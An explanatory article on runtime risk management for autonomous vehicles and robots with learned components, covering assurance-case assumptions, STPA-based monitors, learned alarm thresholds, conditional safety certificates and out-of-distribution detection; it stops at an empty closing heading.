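# Runtime risk management for autonomous vehicles, vessels and robots that use machine learning

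## What is runtime risk management, and why is a safety analysis before deployment not enough?

Runtime risk management means estimating and controlling the risk of an autonomous machine while it operates. It applies to cars, ships, underwater vehicles, aircraft and robots, particularly those whose software learned its behaviour from data. Engineers analyse the machine's dangers before it enters service, but their analysis relies on assumptions about weather, equipment and surroundings that can become false during a journey. Runtime methods keep checking these assumptions and use the results to estimate the current risk. The machine or a human supervisor then responds, usually by slowing down, changing course or stopping.

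*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) studies a self-driving car in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network plans the car's path and speed using images from three forward-facing cameras. A separate automatic emergency braking system uses radar, and it overrides the network and brakes when the car's stopping distance exceeds the distance to the object ahead. Suppose another vehicle has stopped in the lane and rain is beginning.

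The car is a cyber-physical system, meaning a machine in which software senses and controls physical processes. Its camera-based driver is a learning-enabled component, so its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's description of what a stopped vehicle looks like. Safety engineers describe the scene as a chain of events. The hazard, or source of danger, is an obstruction in the road. A threat is an event that can start the chain, here the vehicle standing in the lane. A barrier is anything that keeps the chain from going further. This car has two barriers, the learned driver, which should slow down in time, and emergency braking as a backup. If the learned driver fails, the car approaches the obstruction too fast. Engineers call this the top event, the point at which control of the hazard is lost but harm can still be avoided. If the braking also fails,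 the consequence is a collision.

Risk combines the likelihood of harmful outcomes with their severity, and it depends on the situation. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous event, which is the hazard as it occurs in a particular scenario. Approaching a stopped vehicle at walking pace on a dry road is one such event, and approaching it at 50 km/h in rain is another. In the CARLA car, rain weakened both barriers because it affected the neural network's commands and added noise to the radar. An analyst who ignored the weather and treated the barriers as independent would overestimate how much protection they give together in rain.

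### What the analysis takes for granted

Before such a car goes into service, its developers assemble an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that the system is safe enough in a stated environment. That environment is the operational design domain: the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system should work. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, wrote the core of such an argument as a theorem:

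A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the design, R is the safety requirement, and A₁ to Aₙ are assumptions, for example that the radar can pick out a stopped vehicle at 35 metres. The theorem states that the design meets the requirement if the assumptions hold. If one fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software, because developers already test that software very thoroughly against its written requirements. A runtime monitor checks the system or its surroundings during operation and reports the result, and the assumptions in the assurance case are obvious things for it to check.

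Weather is the easiest assumption to quantify. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained the object detector YOLOv12 on a large collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in a separate set of images it found. It found 65% overall, 65% in clear daytime, 58% on rainy nights and an estimated 25% in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog estimate is based on 22 people, of whom the detector found five, so the drop is believable but its size is very uncertain. These percentages also do not translate directly into pedestrians missed on the road, because a moving car gets many images of the same person. But a developer who saw only the overall 65% would not know that fog was a problem, or that the test had hardly covered it.

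Components also fail in combinations that their designers ruled out. In August 2005 the air data unit of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart software assumed that at most one was faulty, and the autopilot began responding to what were in effect random inputs. Rushby argues that a monitor could not feasibly have checked this assumption directly, because software cannot always tell which component is faulty. A looser alternative is to raise an alarm whenever software departs from the behaviour that engineers recorded during testing.

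Learning-enabled components add a further difficulty because they can receive out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data they were trained on. When Volvo began testing in Australia in 2017, its system encountered kangaroos. According to the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, the company had trained the system to recognise deer and elk and predict their paths, and the predictions failed on kangaroos because they move so differently. Engineers can list a broken radar as a possible failure before deployment, but they cannot list an animal that nobody thought of, and a neural network will still produce an output when it encounters one.

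### The price of assuming the worst

One answer is to design for the worst conditions the car could ever meet. The arithmetic of braking shows what that costs. A car at speed v that takes τ seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a needs a distance

d = vτ + v²/2a

to stop. Take 50 km/h and a delay of half a second. With illustrative decelerations of 7 m/s² on a dry road, 4 on a wet one and 1 on ice, the car needs about 21, 31 and 103 metres. A car that always allowed for ice would have to keep more than 100 metres of clear road ahead of it on a dry street in July, or crawl. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argued that established static methods lead to worst-case assumptions so strict that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost.

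Too much caution can also be unsafe. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that includes safe distances between cars. Developers fix its parameters in advance. Human drivers break these rules quite often, so a car that follows them among human drivers may make overly cautious manoeuvres, which might not improve safety and may reduce it.

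The jet engine is a starker case, because its safe limits in normal operation differ from those in an emergency. Engine control software normally keeps a 6.6% margin from surge, an airflow instability that can cost thrust or destroy the engine, and limits turbine blade temperature to 813 °C. In an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues would accept a margin of 1% and a temperature of 1,730 °C, because harm to the engine is then the smaller danger (*Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*).

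### Monitoring, analysis, planning and action

A system can instead measure the conditions while it runs and act on them. Schneider and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, organise this as a loop taken from research on self-adaptive software. The system monitors, analyses, plans and executes, then starts again, and all four steps share a set of models. The loop is old, but *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) concludes that self-adaptive systems have largely ignored estimated risk in their decisions.

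The Fraunhofer group divides the work into dynamic capability assessment, dynamic risk assessment and dynamic risk control. The earlier example of the car at 50 km/h can show what each contributes. Suppose that, because of rain, its radar reliably detects a stopped vehicle only within 25 metres.

Dynamic capability assessment estimates what the system can still do safely. It draws on the health of the car's components (radar noise, blurred cameras) and on outside conditions, including whether the car is still within its operational design domain. In the example, the estimate is that emergency braking now covers 25 metres. The group's own method, conditional safety certificates, expresses such results as guarantees that hold under stated conditions. For instance, the car might have a full braking guarantee below some noise level and a weaker one above it. Engineers work out the variants beforehand,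 so the on-board software only has to evaluate simple logical conditions and is fairly easy to build to ordinary safety standards. The method also works across manufacturers. A farm baler that controls the speed and steering of another manufacturer's tractor can set its maximum speed according to the guarantees that the tractor and its sensors supply.

Dynamic risk assessment estimates how dangerous the present or planned situation is, and therefore how much a lost capability matters. Engineers have to decide which features of the scene to observe, how to project them into the future and how to rate the result. On the wet road, the car needs 31 metres to stop and has only 25. If the learned driver misses the stopped vehicle, the emergency braking starts too late and the car hits it at about 25 km/h. In a queue at walking pace, the same radar noise would hardly matter, and the car could carry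 on. Most of the gain over worst-case design comes from this assessment, because it lets the machine keep operating with a fault wherever the fault is harmless.

Dynamic risk control then selects the response. A car travelling at 44 km/h can just stop within 25 metres, according to the braking formula. Limiting its speed to somewhat less than that restores the second barrier and keeps the car moving.

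For every monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks engineers to specify the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the alarm. The deadline is the hard part at 50 km/h, because the car covers nearly 14 metres in a second, more than half the distance the radar gives it. Monitors can also fail, through gaps in coverage, stale readings or wrong thresholds, and an automatic response can do more damage than the fault. Rushby recounts that in 1997 the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 rejected a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. The roll rate was real, and the reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover from a major upset.

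The Fraunhofer scheme also has weaknesses. The same perception software supplies both the driving function and the risk assessment, so an object it misses can be absent from both. In the example, rain both makes the radar noisier and lengthens the stopping distance, and Schneider and colleagues warn that engineers must draw the line between capability and risk carefully where the two overlap. Predicting risk may also require learned models, and it is an open question whether any safety measures work as well for those as for conventional software. The group therefore keeps a simple, conventional layer of protection as the final safeguard. The dynamic layers should work well enough that this last layer hardly ever has to act, but it stays in place, much as the radar braking stays in the car however low the estimated risk.

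### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2008 set out most of the ideas behind runtime risk management. Wardziński's *Safety Assurance Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2008) compares two strategies. Engineers can identify hazardous sequences of events in advance and design barriers against them, or they can build a vehicle that assesses the risk of its possible actions and carries out the safest. Rushby proposed doing part of certification during operation, by monitoring properties taken from the assurance case. Schneider and colleagues count this among the first proposals of its kind. In 2009 Kurd and colleagues, at York and Oxford, used the name "Dynamic Risk Management" for their work on engines, which they modelled on a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They presented a framework and an outline safety argument, but much of the system had yet to be built. DARPA,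 the US defence research agency, later supported larger demonstrations through its *Assured Autonomy* programme. The programme's goal was "continual assurance", which developers provide provisionally at design time and then monitor and update as the system and its environment change. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first results: a small aircraft that stopped taxiing when something obscured its camera, a military ground vehicle that steered around obstacles, and an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor. DARPA gave no failure rates, and Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said that important work remained before real-world use. A Vanderbilt University team on the underwater project developed the design tools that Hartsell and colleagues, also at Vanderbilt, later used to model their car's hazards.

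### Two meanings of risk

Engineers must decide what risk means before a machine can act on it, and the standards differ. According to Salem and colleagues, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, a session at the electronic design conference DATE, listed the choice between these definitions among the open problems of runtime risk management. A safety committee can discuss both definitions, but software needs a rule for turning an estimate into an action, and the two definitions can lead to different actions.

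The detector data show how. Herd and colleagues had a single example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain count gives a detection rate of zero. Their method instead blends the count with a prior assumption and tracks how much of the result is still assumption:

u = W/(N + W)

N is the number of observations and W is the weight of the prior, here 2. For the truck, u is 0.67 and the estimated detection rate is 0.33. A second detector that had found 1,000 out of 3,000 trucks would also have an estimated rate of 0.33, but its u would be below 0.001. If the possible crash is equally severe, the two cases carry the same risk under the first definition but not under the second. It seems right to treat them differently. The second detector has a known weakness, so the car needs a lower speed or a better detector. Little is known about the first detector, so the car needs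 extra margin until someone collects more data.

Engineers therefore have to decide how cautious to be when evidence is missing. Switching from a pessimistic to an optimistic prior raised the estimated detection rate for people in fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28. If the car may drive only when this rate is above a limit between those two values, the choice of prior, rather than the data, determines whether it may drive.

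Schneider and colleagues observe that treating all uncertainty as danger would also make a machine react far too often, because uncertainty estimates for learned perception are often very high. They suggest combining estimates over successive moments. Hartsell and colleagues keep the first definition of risk, likelihood times severity, and account for uncertainty through the inputs to that calculation. An unfamiliar camera image lowers the estimated probability that the learned driver will slow down in time, which raises the estimated collision risk before anything has gone wrong.

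## How does a hazard analysis tell engineers what to monitor?

A car's computers exchange more signals than engineers can monitor. A hazard analysis helps engineers choose which to monitor by tracing each possible accident back to conditions that software can observe. Several research groups have built monitors using one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT.

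STPA treats safety as a problem of control, whereas older methods mostly look for components that can break. It attributes accidents to a controller, human or automatic, that gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft that lands on legs. The legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration sets off the touchdown signal, and the computer shuts down the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. No component has broken, and the program correctly follows the computer's process model, meaning its internal estimate of the situation, but that model is wrong.

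### Emergency braking, step by step

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. Radar and a camera estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead, which may be a car or a pedestrian. As the gap closes, the system warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, then brakes fully.

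The analysis starts with the losses to prevent, which here are death or injury, damage to the car or other property, and loss of reputation. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as an unsafe distance to the object ahead or an inappropriate speed. They restate each hazard as a constraint that the whole system must meet to avoid it, such as always keeping a safe distance.

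The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that shows what controls what and what information comes back. The driver is at the top, the brake and speed controllers are in the middle, and the throttle and brake pedal are at the bottom. The emergency braking controller commands the brakes, warns the driver, and sends the speed controller a status number from 0 (no braking) to 3 (full braking). When the number is not 0, the speed controller should release the throttle.

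The analysts then go through the commands and ask how each could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities:

- the controller does not give the command when it is needed;
- it gives the command when that is dangerous;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

For braking, a hazard analysis yields entries such as "no braking although a collision is imminent" and "braking although the road is clear". A partial list for three signals (braking, status and throttle) already has 15 entries. Each entry needs a context, because braking that is early enough on a dry road may be too late on snow.

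Finally, the analysts look for causes, which they write up as loss scenarios. In one scenario the car brakes and accelerates at the same time. The speed controller may ignore the status number, the number may arrive late, or the braking controller may never have updated it. Gautham and colleagues turned each cause into a condition that a monitor can check:

| Cause | What the monitor checks | Where | When the check applies |
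|---|---|---|---|
| Speed controller ignores the status | The throttle is released | Speed controller | The status is 1, 2 or 3 |
| Status arrives late | The interval between messages is below a limit | Network between the controllers | Any two successive messages |
| Braking controller does not update the status | The status is not 0 | Braking controller | Deceleration exceeds a limit |

One monitoring scheme includes a network monitor, which checks the timing and integrity of messages, and data monitors, which check the values from sensors and other controllers. It also has two functional monitors, which compare what a controller does with what it should do in a given state.

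Analyzing a complete vehicle produces a much longer table. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that STPA can yield up to a few thousand requirements for an autonomous vehicle ecosystem or a helicopter operation, and that methods for ranking them are lacking. STPA does not itself rate the risk of its findings. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a function that takes a context and an unsafe command and returns the hazards, the losses and a measure of risk. Engineers could then add monitors for the riskiest pairs of context and command first.

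### Two faults in a simulated car

To test the monitors, Gautham and colleagues injected two faults into their simulation. The first corrupted the status number, so when the braking controller applied the brakes, the speed controller received no indication of it and kept the throttle open. Four seconds into the run, the gap had shrunk to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The functional monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before the gap became unsafe. The monitors on the network and at the speed controller detected nothing because the conditions they checked were not violated. The messages arrived on time, and the speed controller did what it should do at status 0.

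The second fault simulated an attack in which a malicious device sent sporadic messages over the car's internal network, delaying the distance and speed readings on their way to the braking controller. This time two monitors responded. The network monitor detected the delay, and the functional monitor at the braking controller later found that the car was not slowing down even though the time to collision had fallen below the time needed to stop. Checking close to the cause allowed earlier detection, and the later check gave a second chance to catch the fault.

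The experiment tested two faults in one simulated car, which is too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. It does show that where a monitor is placed matters as much as the condition it checks. STPA helps with placement because it ties every cause to a particular part of the control structure. Engineers need another source for the limits, such as how long a gap between messages is too long or how hard the car must be braking before a status of 0 is suspicious.

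### An unsafe command as a formula

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, take the limits from data. They first write each unsafe command in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. One of their six rules for driving is

G[t₀, tₑ] ( HWT < β ∧ RS > 0 ∧ RS′ > 0 ∧ ¬decelerate ⇒ F[0, T] H₃ )

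HWT is the headway time, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's speed. RS is the car's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead, and RS′ is the rate of change of RS. G means "always" and F means "at some point", each within the time limits in brackets. H₃ is the hazard of getting too close. The rule means that, at every moment of the drive, if the headway time is below β, the car is closing in, its closing speed is increasing, and the controller is not slowing it down, then the car will get too close within time T.

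A car travelling at 50 km/h, 25 metres behind a slower vehicle, has a headway time of 1.8 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm if β is 2.5 seconds, the gap is closing ever faster and the controller is holding the car's speed. During operation, the monitor checks only the part of the rule before the arrow. The part after the arrow is the prediction that justifies the alarm. The rule does not specify causes, so a programming error and an attack set off the same alarm. The monitor needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so it can be used with a neural network whose inner workings nobody can read.

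Engineers choose the hazards and the variables by hand. Software can then list every combination of context and command, and simulation can help find the dangerous ones. Three of the driving rules cover the opposite danger, in which a car slows to a halt with no vehicle close ahead and risks being hit from behind.

### Learning the thresholds

To find β, Zhou and colleagues injected faults into simulations and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. For a rule with an upper limit, such as HWT < β, let r be the limit minus the observed value. If r is negative, the rule misses a dangerous run. If r is large and positive, the limit is looser than it has to be and will cause false alarms. The learning procedure minimises the average of

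e⁻ʳ + r − 1/(r + e⁻²ʳ)

over the hazardous runs. This expression grows exponentially as r becomes more negative but only about linearly as r becomes more positive. A missed hazard therefore costs far more than a somewhat loose limit, and the procedure settles on a limit just wide enough to include the dangerous runs.

The tests included 4,800 simulations of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system used on real cars, and 8,820 simulations of each of two artificial pancreas systems, which measure blood sugar and control an insulin pump. Between 34% and 40% of the simulations ended in a hazard. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hazards that the monitor caught, and a perfect score is 1.

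| Simulated system | Thresholds | F1 | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot | Not learned | 0.66 | 12% | 29% |
| OpenPilot | Learned | 0.97 | 5% | under 1% |
| Pancreas, Glucosym simulator | Not learned | 0.81 | 30% | 1% |
| Pancreas, Glucosym simulator | Learned | 0.96 | 2% | 1% |
| Pancreas, UVA-Padova simulator | Not learned | 0.89 | 4% | 2% |
| Pancreas, UVA-Padova simulator | Learned | 0.97 | 3% | under 1% |

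For each system, both rows use the same rules, so the difference in results comes entirely from the numbers in those rules. For driving, learning those numbers made an unusable monitor into a good one.

The data used to learn thresholds had to include failures. The pancreas monitor missed 27% of hazards when its thresholds came only from fault-free runs, compared with 2% when they came from faulty runs. Thresholds learned from one group of patients also missed 8% of hazards in other patients, while thresholds fitted to each patient missed almost none. A manufacturer can hardly collect dangerous episodes from every patient or every car, so this method depends heavily on realistic simulation.

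The false alarm rate also makes these alarms seem rarer than they would to a driver, because it counts samples that each cover only a fifth of a second of driving. Zhou and colleagues also counted whole stretches of simulation, each shorter than 30 seconds, and found a rate of 4%. At that rate a driver would get a false alarm at least every 13 minutes, although ordinary traffic may produce fewer than simulations full of injected faults. A second model, which estimates the time remaining before the hazard, helped filter out implausible alarms and cut the sample-based rate for driving by 61%.

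On average, the driving monitor raised its alarms two to three seconds before the hazard, and the pancreas monitor about 100 minutes before. That gives the patient time to check the pump, but the driver has to notice the alarm, understand it and take over while the car travels 30 or 40 metres at city speed. A baseline monitor that predicted the car's motion from a physical model did far worse, missing 90% of the hazards and, on average, raising its alarms after the hazard had occurred.

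A neural network trained on the same driving data scored slightly higher than the rules, 0.99 against 0.97, though they tied when counted by stretches. But an engineer can read the rules, and checking them adds 2.6 microseconds to a control cycle, compared with 18 milliseconds for the network.

The only evidence from outside simulation comes from medicine. On records from a six-month clinical trial with 168 diabetes patients, the rule-based monitor reached an F1 score of 0.86. This is clearly lower than the simulated results, but respectable given that real patients choose when to eat and exercise. Nobody has yet reported a comparable test of the driving rules on real roads.

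### Certificates with conditions attached

A monitored condition can trigger an alarm. It can also determine which guarantees one machine may currently give another, as in the Fraunhofer group's conditional safety certificates (ConSerts). In the group's example, different companies built the baler and the tractor, and the difficulty is that the baler's manufacturer knows nothing about the tractor's safety.

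Schneider and colleagues make the baler's manufacturer responsible for the whole tractor-baler combination. Its engineers start from hazards such as unwanted acceleration or steering during baling. They handle causes inside the baler with ordinary safety engineering. For causes outside the baler, they set requirements for the tractor and any extra sensors, or specify conditions that the baler must check during operation. The tractor's own certificate lists what the tractor can guarantee and under which conditions.

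When the farmer connects the machines, the sensors and the tractor first check which of their guarantees currently hold and pass these to the baling application. The application compares them with its demands to determine what it can guarantee for the combination. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction for practitioners, describes this logic as Boolean success trees, in which true-or-false conditions combine into a guarantee. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument behind every variant before the machine goes on sale.

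Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, worked out an example with numbers. Two trucks drive close together to save fuel, a human drives the first, and software controls the speed of the second. The second truck can guarantee a safe distance at the closest spacing if three conditions hold:

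- messages from the first truck arrive within 300 milliseconds;
- the second truck's own speed measurement is healthy;
- the first truck guarantees that the speed it reports is at most 2 km/h too high.

The first truck gives that last guarantee while its two independent speed measurements, from the wheels and the engine, both work. If the wheel measurement fails, it can guarantee only 4 km/h. The second truck then drops to a weaker guarantee with a larger gap, and the trucks continue driving close together. If the conditions for neither level are met, close driving ends.

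With the weaker guarantee on reported speed, the trucks need a larger gap between them. If the reported speed is too high, the first truck's braking distance, v²/2a, looks longer than it is, and the second truck follows too closely. At 80 km/h and a deceleration of 9.81 m/s², an error of 2 km/h requires about 1.3 metres of extra gap, and an error of 4 km/h about 2.6 metres. After losing a sensor, the trucks therefore have to drive a little over a metre further apart and use some extra fuel.

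Reich and colleagues derive these certificates from a Digital Dependability Identity, a linked set of models that contains a system's assurance case and the evidence behind it, including hazard analyses. The much smaller version on board keeps only the guarantees, the demands and the conditions to monitor, but engineers can trace each of these to the argument that justified it.

The simple logic of ConSerts also limits them. A message delay of 299 milliseconds satisfies the condition and one of 301 does not, although the danger is practically the same. Schneider and colleagues suggest extending the logic to probabilities. The certificates also depend on engineers having foreseen the variants. A machine in a situation between or beyond those variants has to fall back on a weaker guarantee, and it can do so only if its conditions reveal the situation.

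### When the assurance case stops being true

A dynamic safety case applies the same idea to the full argument. Engineers attach a measurement to a claim in the assurance case, and when the measurement contradicts the claim, every claim that depends on it loses support. Suppose one claim is that emergency braking can stop the car from 50 km/h on a wet road. It depends on two others: that the radar detects a stopped vehicle at 35 metres, and that the brakes achieve 4 m/s². If rain cuts the radar's range to 25 metres, the radar claim fails, and so does the argument for stopping from 50 km/h. The brake claim still holds, and engineers can use it to justify a lower speed.

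Other claims are statistical, and no single reading can refute them. Suppose a case includes the claim that the car misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand. If that were true, five or more misses in a thousand encounters would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so a manufacturer that observed that many would have good reason to withdraw the claim for every car with that software.

A car cannot count the pedestrians it has missed, so engineers have to monitor something else. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of safety engineers who want to monitor the probability of missing a pedestrian at a crossing. The specialists who build the detector can offer only substitutes, such as the disagreement among several neural networks, the time of day, the weather and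 the car's speed. These substitutes can look normal even when the detector misses pedestrians more often than the safety claim allows. For example, networks with similar training can agree with each other because they all miss the same person. Engineers therefore also have to justify, in the assurance case, their assumption that the substitutes reflect the probability of a miss.

The process comes from autotech.agil, a German project with about 40 partner institutions and four prototype vehicles. The process leaves the choice of thresholds to others, and the partners did not find a simple way to derive the car's response from the measurements. They also did not fully trace each measurement back to the safety requirement behind it. A dynamic safety case needs that link to show which claim a bad reading undermines.

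### What STPA has to add for learned components

Analysts can usually explain an unsafe command from a conventional controller by examining its program and inputs. If a neural network fails to brake, the cause may be its training data or the way its developers rewarded it during training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none examined the internal workings of the learned component.

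DeepSTPA extends the hazard analysis method STPA in two ways. It treats the developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe, and it follows the data through the layers of the network. It was applied to a network that had learned emergency braking by trial and error, with rewards for good behaviour. Ordinary STPA finds that the network may fail to give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA also finds an incomplete reward, which might leave out one of the system's secondary goals, and a network layer that compresses the image so much that useful detail is lost.

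Qi and colleagues rate their method as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, though they rate their own as slower and more difficult. These ratings are their own judgement, and they support them with neither a count of additional hazards nor a test by independent analysts. Most of the new findings lead to better training rather than to monitors. A car on the road cannot measure whether its reward was incomplete and can only check for the consequences, such as a failure to brake when the time to collision is short. *RL-STPA* (2026) likewise reinterprets the steps of STPA for control policies learned by a neural network, on the grounds that their behaviour emerges from training and does not correspond neatly to engineered parts.

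### What the analysis leaves out

STPA's four categories cover every way a listed command can be unsafe, but people still have to identify the commands, contexts and causes. A monitor based on the analysis will miss whatever they overlooked.

In the braking experiment, if the analysts had overlooked the possibility of the braking controller failing to update its status, they would have had no reason to put a monitor at that controller. The monitors on the network and at the speed controller would have raised no alarm while the gap shrank to 1.9 metres.

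Zhou and colleagues probed for such gaps with a simulated attacker who knew every rule and threshold and interfered with the controller only while no rule applied. These attacks caused no hazards with the learned thresholds, but some succeeded when headway thresholds were below one second. The result is encouraging for the situations that the rules describe, but Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker who found a dangerous context missing from the list could still succeed. Rules with untuned thresholds can also do harm. When Zhou and colleagues used them to guide the training of neural networks for driving, the F1 score of their best network fell from 0.99 to 0.95.

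If a hazard analysis misses a cause, the omission does less harm when some monitors check effects instead of causes. In the network attack, the check on message timing was faster, but it can detect only problems with messages. The check on whether the car slows down in time would also respond to an unlisted cause, provided the distance readings were correct. Engineers therefore have good reason to monitor causes for early warning and effects to cover what the analysis missed.

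Even a monitor that checks effects covers only the hazards that can be described with its variables. The six driving rules use the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, so none of them covers a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The monitor also relies on the same sensor readings as the controller, and Zhou and colleagues assume that some other mechanism protects those readings.

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes how a risk model often labels only some possible situations as safe or dangerous. Engineers can let the machine operate in unlabelled situations until they learn of a danger, or keep it out of them until they have evidence of safety. Monitors of the kind described here take the first approach, so the absence of an alarm means only that no known danger is present. The second approach is safer, but if applied strictly it would keep a car off most roads.

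Engineers have ways to find omissions earlier. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives loss scenarios a fixed structure so that reviewers can look for gaps. This should help them find forgotten causes, but it should help less when an object is missing from the control diagram. Schubert and colleagues supplement the analysis from the bottom up by asking the people who build each function how it fails. These specialists bring up problems such as direct sunlight, an overheating camera or a plastic bag over the lens, and the remedies can be as simple as a temperature reading and a signal that the camera is impaired. For learned components, engineers can also add detectors that compare what the machine encounters with the training data, so they can flag unfamiliar inputs without a list of dangers.

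## How can a system detect inputs that its learned components were not trained for?

A neural network that classifies road users gives a score to each class it knows and converts the scores z₁, …, zₙ into percentages with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

The percentages a classifier assigns to its classes always add up to 100, so a network trained only on deer, elk and cattle must divide 100% among those three when shown a kangaroo. The percentages depend only on the differences between the classes' scores, and wider gaps give the leading class a higher percentage. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give it 67%, while scores of 6, 3 and 0 give it 95%. A high percentage means that one known class fits far better than the others, which can happen even when none fits well. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the training data contain no unfamiliar images.

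Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested this kind of confidence on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They tried to tell failing runs from successful ones using four measures based on the model's own percentages. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was between 49% and 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

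A further problem is that an object detector that misses a pedestrian outputs no box for that person, and so no confidence value to check. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) call such misses silent failures in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. A separate monitor can avoid both problems by comparing each input with the training data.

### Scoring how strange an image is

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a monitor that detects when a simulated car with emergency braking receives inputs unlike its training data. One neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and another applies the brakes. The 8,160 training images had rain settings of at most 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100.

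The monitor uses a third network, a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image x into a code of 1,024 numbers. It outputs a range of plausible codes rather than a single one, in the form of a bell curve for each number. The decoder takes a code from that range and redraws the image as x′. Training rewards accurate redrawing and keeps the bell curves close to a standard shape. The strangeness score is the squared difference between the two images, added up over all pixels:

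s = ‖x − x′‖²

The decoder was trained only on dry or slightly wet scenes, so it should reconstruct a downpour badly, and the score should rise. Heavy rain is easy to detect because it changes most of the image. A distant kangaroo covers few pixels, so it adds little to the score even if the decoder leaves it out completely.

### From a score to a p-value

The score has no natural scale, so the monitor compares it with the scores of familiar images that the autoencoder has not trained on. Cai and Koutsoukos set aside 2,040 such images for calibration. With n calibration images, the conformal p-value of a new image is

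p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (1 + n)

Suppose three of 199 calibration images score at least as high as the new one. Then p = (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it ranks in the top four 2% of the time. Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the two ones in the formula, which makes almost no difference with 2,040 images.

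### Adding up the evidence

A p-value of 0.02 proves little by itself, because one familiar image in fifty has a value that small. Cai and Koutsoukos combine many p-values in a martingale, which behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by

ε p^(ε−1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5 the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.04 then multiplies the total by 2.5, a value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a value of 1 halves it. On familiar images the p-values should be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case the factor averages exactly 1, and the total has no tendency to grow. Five p-values of 0.04 in a row raise it to 98. A fair game reaches 98 at any point with a probability of at most 1/98, so a total that high is good evidence that the images are unfamiliar. To avoid having to pick one ε, the monitor averages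 over all of them:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

In the autoencoder version, the decoder redraws each frame several times, for example ten, from different codes. This gives ten p-values and one M for the frame. A running sum then collects the evidence from successive frames:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ)

Subtracting δ keeps S near zero on familiar images, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. In one setting from the experiment, δ = 6 and τ = 156, so if log M stays at 14, S grows by 8 per frame and the alarm comes after 20 frames, or one second at the simulator's 20 frames per second.

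Cai and Koutsoukos also built a faster version. It uses a network that maps familiar images close to a single point, and an image's score is its distance from that point. The detector then computes the martingale over a sliding window of recent frames.

### What the guarantee covers

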